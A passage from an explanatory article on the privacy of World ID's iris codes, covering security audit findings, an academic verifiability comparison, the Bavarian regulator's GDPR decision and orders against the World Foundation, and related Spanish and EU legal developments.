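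Most of these flaws threatened the promise of one World ID per person, but two threatened privacy. The program left pictures and codes in the phone's memory after it finished, and it reused a random value as the slope instead of choosing a new one. The auditors warned that the reuse might have let statistical attacks recover part of an iris code. A comment in the code marked the reused value to be replaced later.

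The project left two related suggestions unresolved: to avoid splitting the same code repeatedly with new random numbers, and to make the shares less open to statistical analysis. Least Authority had found no workable attack, but called its analysis preliminary. On the first suggestion, the company replied that the change was beyond the scope of the project and that it was still discussing the design.

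### What outsiders can verify

Unlike auditors, who can read private code, the public has to rely on what the project publishes. *BioBind* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) examines which steps of a sign-up outsiders could verify from published descriptions of several biometric systems, including World ID. The researchers, from Shenzhen University, also propose their own protocol, so they have an interest in showing what its rivals lack.

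The outside experts accept that the parties in World ID's published matching protocol can privately check whether a newcomer is unique. They mark two later steps as "not established". One is whether an outsider can verify that the system adds the correct entry to its database after the check. The other is whether the result of the check still holds when the system acts on it. For example, someone might start two sign-ups at once. Each check would correctly find no match, because neither code is in the database yet, and the person would end up with two credentials.

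"Not established" doesn't mean that World ID has this fault. Least Authority, which had access to the sign-up service's code in 2024, found that the service added new members correctly and kept its databases synchronized. Wang and colleagues want the public to be able to verify this without relying on an auditor. Their own protocol is not ready to replace World ID's. It needs a trusted enrolment station that handles unencrypted biometric data, and they have not fully integrated it with a matching system.

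Their comparison also covers two World ID drafts that matter more for privacy, WIP-201 and WIP-202. These describe a way to check later that the person using a World ID is the one who enrolled. World's documented Face Auth does this check on the phone. Under the drafts, images would instead go to a cloud enclave, a sealed environment meant to keep data hidden even from the server's operator. The enclave would compare the images, and a zero-knowledge proof would then tie the result to the user's credential.

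These are drafts, and Wang and colleagues did not audit the live service. If World adopted these drafts, Blania could no longer tell users that their biometrics stay on the phone. Users would have to trust the enclave's hardware and the code inside it, much as they now have to trust the Orb.

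## Why the Bavarian regulator did not accept that the codes are anonymous

The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, covers only personal data. If iris codes are anonymous, the law does not apply to storing them and gives users no right to have them erased. The World Foundation argued that they are anonymous before BayLDA, the Bavarian data protection authority for the private sector, which leads the European case because the foundation's only establishment in the European Economic Area is a Bavarian subsidiary. The authority opened its investigation in April 2023 and decided against the foundation in December 2024. It held that iris codes, whether whole or split, are both personal data and biometric data.

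### The orders

BayLDA reprimanded the foundation for storing iris codes as plain text from 24 July 2023 to 14 May 2024. It also issued these orders, once for the codes and again for the shares:

| What the foundation must do | Time allowed once the decision is final |
|---|---|
| Erase what it collected up to 13 December 2024 | One week |
| Stop storing and comparing new data until consent and erasure are in place | One week |
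| Give people a way to have their data erased | One month |
| Obtain explicit consent for storage and later comparisons | Two months |

The foundation faces a penalty of 50,000 euros for each of these eight orders it ignores and 5,000 euros for each of eight further orders to report on compliance, up to 440,000 euros in total. The authority left open whether to also fine the foundation for the violations themselves, and remarked that storing several million people's codes insecurely for almost a year was not obviously minor.

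The foundation said it had voluntarily erased the whole codes when it introduced the split system. BayLDA could not verify this, so it ordered them erased as a precaution. The foundation had also given two dates for the change, 15 May 2024 in one letter and 8 May in another.

The authority had only slides and contracts for the first version of the split system and postponed a technical examination, so its decision does not judge the system's security.

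### Nearly ten months of plain text

The foundation said it protected the database of "plain text" codes with encryption and access restrictions that went well beyond industry standards. BayLDA replied that encrypting a database protects the data if a hard drive is stolen, but a running system has to decrypt the codes to compare them. An intruder in the live system could read them, and a government could order the foundation to hand them over.

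People can't replace their eyes after a leak. Because users may sign up at 18, the regulator considered risks over about 80 years, up to 2100. It wanted protection built into the stored data and named multiparty computation as one acceptable method if the project implemented it well.

Some of the regulator's technical claims are weaker. It suggested that someone could partly reconstruct an iris from a code and find signs of an eye melanoma, but cited no experiment. It also described the matching test backwards, saying that a small Hamming distance indicates a new user. Neither weakness affects its main objection, which was that one break-in could expose every code in usable form.

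The project's public statements during those months were partly accurate. At the OpenAI Forum, Blania acknowledged the central server but spoke of "no data custody". On 23 December 2023, BayLDA wrote to the project that its protection of the codes was inadequate. Personal Custody, announced three months later, left the readable codes on the server.

The regulator noted that the project's own consent form described the iris code as biometric data that needed particular care. This description also undercut Blania's statement to Blockworks that the project had no biometric database.

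### Does a code identify anyone without a name?

The foundation argued that the codes are not linked to a name, a World ID or any other identifier. It said it treated them as personal data only as a precaution.

BayLDA answered that, under the GDPR, a person is identifiable if someone can single them out from others, even without learning their name. The uniqueness check does this when it matches a newcomer to one enrolled person. The result determines whether the newcomer gets a World ID and can claim tokens.

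The foundation cited *Breyer*, a 2016 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on changing internet addresses. The court had said that data are not personal if linking them to someone is illegal or would take disproportionate effort. BayLDA considered the comparison poor because a changing internet address can be linked to a person only through other records, such as an internet provider's, while an iris code describes a lasting feature of one person's body.

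This is the strongest part of the decision because it does not depend on a hypothetical attacker. The system itself is designed to recognise people who have enrolled before.

The iris codes were also less separate from other identifiers than the foundation's argument suggests. At sign-up, the server received the iris code together with the public key of the person's World ID. The project also received people's network addresses whenever they used their World IDs. In spring 2024, it offered users a way to erase their codes, but to find the right code it would have needed either a record linking it to the user or a fresh scan.

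### The "non-public" algorithm

The foundation also argued that outsiders could not produce matching codes, because they had neither an Orb nor its "proprietary, non-public" algorithm. BayLDA replied that the project used a lightly modified version of John Daugman's standard iris-recognition method. An employee or a hacker could leak the modifications, and an outsider's code would only have to be similar enough to match.

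The project's own publications contradict the claim of secrecy. The repository of open-iris, the project's software for computing iris codes, has a suggested citation dated 2023, before the foundation made this argument in May 2024. The published version may differ from the one on the Orbs, but an outsider does not need an exact copy to find a match.

The foundation had a better defence in its claim that ordinary pictures lack the resolution and infrared light that the Orb uses. BayLDA asserted that sufficiently sharp photos from social media or job sites would be enough, but reported no test. Still, other infrared iris cameras exist, and since Personal Custody was introduced, people have had suitable pictures of their own eyes on their phones. Someone with the iris codes and a person's phone might not need a camera.

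### Who held the first shares

Two companies held the shares of the iris codes in the first split system. One was Worldcoin Europe GmbH (called ZipCode GmbH until June 2024), which the foundation wholly owned. The other was the German subsidiary of Tools for Humanity, though BayLDA names the American parent as the party to the contract in one passage. Both holders were processors under the GDPR, meaning they handled the data on the foundation's instructions.

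The foundation said that it could not recombine the shares, and pointed to a contractual penalty for merging them. The regulator was not convinced, because the foundation could change its instructions to both companies at any time and could waive the penalty, which was owed to it. The companies were also closely connected and had no opposing interests that would lead either of them to resist. The regulator compared the arrangement to one organisation keeping two databases and assigning a different employee to each.

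Both companies also used Amazon's cloud. Amazon had agreed only to its standard data processing terms, which included no penalty for merging the shares. The foundation considered it implausible that a hacker would break into both databases or that Amazon would combine them. The authority replied that hackers had once stolen a master key to Microsoft's cloud, and that a very large biometric database would attract unusually capable attackers.

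According to the foundation's slides, both companies also received a new user's whole code at sign-up, before the system split it into shares. Least Authority, which had reviewed the program that spring, described the codes as already split when they arrived. If the slides were right, either company could have copied new codes without the other's help.

BayLDA had a more basic objection, which is that the foundation didn't need to merge the shares to recognise someone. The two companies each computed a partial result, and Tools for Humanity combined the results. A small example shows how this works. Suppose the stored code is 1, −1, 1, and that each pair of shares adds up to the code modulo 7. A newcomer arrives with the same code:

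| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Dot product with the newcomer's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A's share | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 − 5 + 2 = 0 |
| Company B's share | 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 − 1 + 6 = 10, or 3 modulo 7 |

Neither result is meaningful alone, but together they give 3, a match in all three positions. The companies have therefore recognised the newcomer without rebuilding the stored code.

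Part of this criticism does not apply to the universities and other outside operators that joined later, because the foundation does not own them. But if they are also processors, they still act on the foundation's instructions. BayLDA said its assessment might change if an independent third party held some of the shares "on its own authority". Whether the new operators hold their shares that way depends on their contracts.

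Even that might not make the shares anonymous, because the regulator also relied on the system's purpose of recognising people, which stays the same whoever runs the computers. Under this reasoning, the foundation would still need consent and have to erase data on request.

### "Is this person new?" or "Who is this?"

The GDPR has stricter rules for biometric data used "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person". The foundation said its purpose was instead to learn whether someone was a new human user or an existing one, which it compared to sorting people into categories.

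BayLDA distinguished three uses of biometrics:

- **Verification** compares a person with one stored record, as when someone claims to be a particular employee.
- **Identification** compares a person with many stored records to see whether one matches.
- **Categorisation** reads a trait directly from the body, such as eye colour, and needs no stored record of the individual.

The uniqueness check is identification under this classification. No feature of an iris shows whether its owner already has a World ID, so the system has to search for that person among everyone who has enrolled. The regulator cited an example from European guidelines in which a shop recognises returning customers by their faces to show them personalised advertisements. The guidelines treat this as unique identification even though the shop doesn't know the customers' names.

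The regulator's reading is more convincing than the foundation's, because it fits the shop example and because a matching record is enough to turn a particular person away. But the foundation has some support in the EU's AI Act, which BayLDA used to interpret the GDPR. The Act defines biometric identification as serving to establish "the identity of a natural person". In everyday language, finding out that someone has been here before is different from finding out who they are, so a court could read "identity" more narrowly than BayLDA did.

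### Erasure and second sign-ups

The foundation's consent form divided the process in two. Users consented to the Orb computing their code and comparing it with the codes already in the database. The foundation relied on its "legitimate interest" in preventing fraud, a legal basis that doesn't require consent, to store the code afterwards and compare it with the codes of people who signed up later.

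As a result, people could withdraw consent only between ticking the box and finishing the sign-up, a period of minutes or at most a few days. Permanent storage began after that. BayLDA said this arrangement, combined with the token reward, gave the impression that the foundation wanted to buy people's iris codes.

The foundation replied that the project was voluntary and that erasure on request would defeat the purpose of World ID, because a person could sign up, have the code erased and sign up again as someone new. It did offer erasure from 2 April to 8 May 2024, but then argued that it had no duty to erase the shares because they were not personal data.

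BayLDA considered the reasons for permanent storage separately:

- **Token payments.** Keeping codes for a limited time would be enough to stop people from collecting the reward repeatedly. With the token worth about two dollars, few would wait for another chance.
- **Bots.** Someone who leaves and later returns still has only one World ID at a time, so erasure does not let that person run a thousand accounts.
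- **Bans.** A person banned from an app could return under a new World ID. Before erasing a code, the foundation could therefore ask the connected apps whether they had blocked its owner, and keep the code only if one had.

The first two answers are good, but the third is harder to carry out than the regulator suggests. A person's nullifier differs from app to app, so somebody would have to give each app the right one. If the foundation did this, it could learn which apps the person uses, which World ID is supposed to hide. The phone might instead prove privately that no app had blocked it, but BayLDA did not work out such a scheme.

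The regulator also said little about actions that each person may perform only once. If an app gives every human one vote, a person could vote, erase the code, sign up again and vote a second time. A waiting period would delay this but would not prevent it if voting stayed open long enough. The foundation is therefore right that erasure weakens the guarantee that each person has only one World ID. The regulator answered that private interests in that guarantee do not justify keeping everyone's biometric data indefinitely against their will.

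### Spain, the appeal and later law

In March 2024, before the Bavarian decision, Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, temporarily barred the project from collecting data in the country. Catalan News' *Iris scanning crypto project Worldcoin ordered to delete all collected data* cites reports that more than 300,000 people in Spain had had their irises scanned. The agency had received complaints that the project scanned minors, informed people poorly and gave them no way to withdraw consent, according to Biometric Update's *Worldcoin calls truce with AEPD ahead of GDPR compliance decision*.

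Biometric Update's *Worldcoin fights Spanish regulator’s ban in court* reports that Preiwisch, the foundation's data protection officer, accused the AEPD of circumventing the GDPR's procedures. Tools for Humanity sued, but the National High Court rejected its challenge. The GDPR limits such emergency measures to three months, and the company then agreed to stay out of Spain until the end of 2024 or until the regulators had finished their reviews. The Spanish measure halted collection but left the question of whether the codes were anonymous to the Bavarian case.

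BayLDA's *First results of the “Worldcoin” investigation* (2024) reports that the foundation could challenge the Bavarian decision at the administrative court in Ansbach, and that the project announced it would. The project complained that the authority had ignored its improvements and that the EU has no clear definition of anonymisation. An appeal delays the orders, because the deadlines start only when the decision is final.

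No court ruling appears to have become public by early December 2026. In October 2025, the Austrian campaign group epicenter.works still treated the European procedure as unfinished. In *Anregung einer amtswegigen Prüfung von „Worldcoin“* (2025), it asked Austria's regulator to stop the scanning in Austria in the meantime and noted that the project's website listed its German operations as suspended. The table of contents of BayLDA's annual report, *15. Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2026), lists no chapter on the case.

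The law on coded data has moved somewhat in the project's favour. In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled, in a dispute between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, that pseudonymised data are not automatically personal data for everyone who receives them. Their status depends on whether the recipient has realistic means of identifying the people concerned. A university that holds one share and cannot get another could cite the ruling to argue that its share is anonymous in its hands.

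The ruling helps the foundation less. If the foundation directs the whole system, it has the means to recognise every enrolled person, even if no single operator does. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a similar test to the GDPR's definition of personal data. Under that change, the foundation would still have to show that it could not use the shares to single anyone out.
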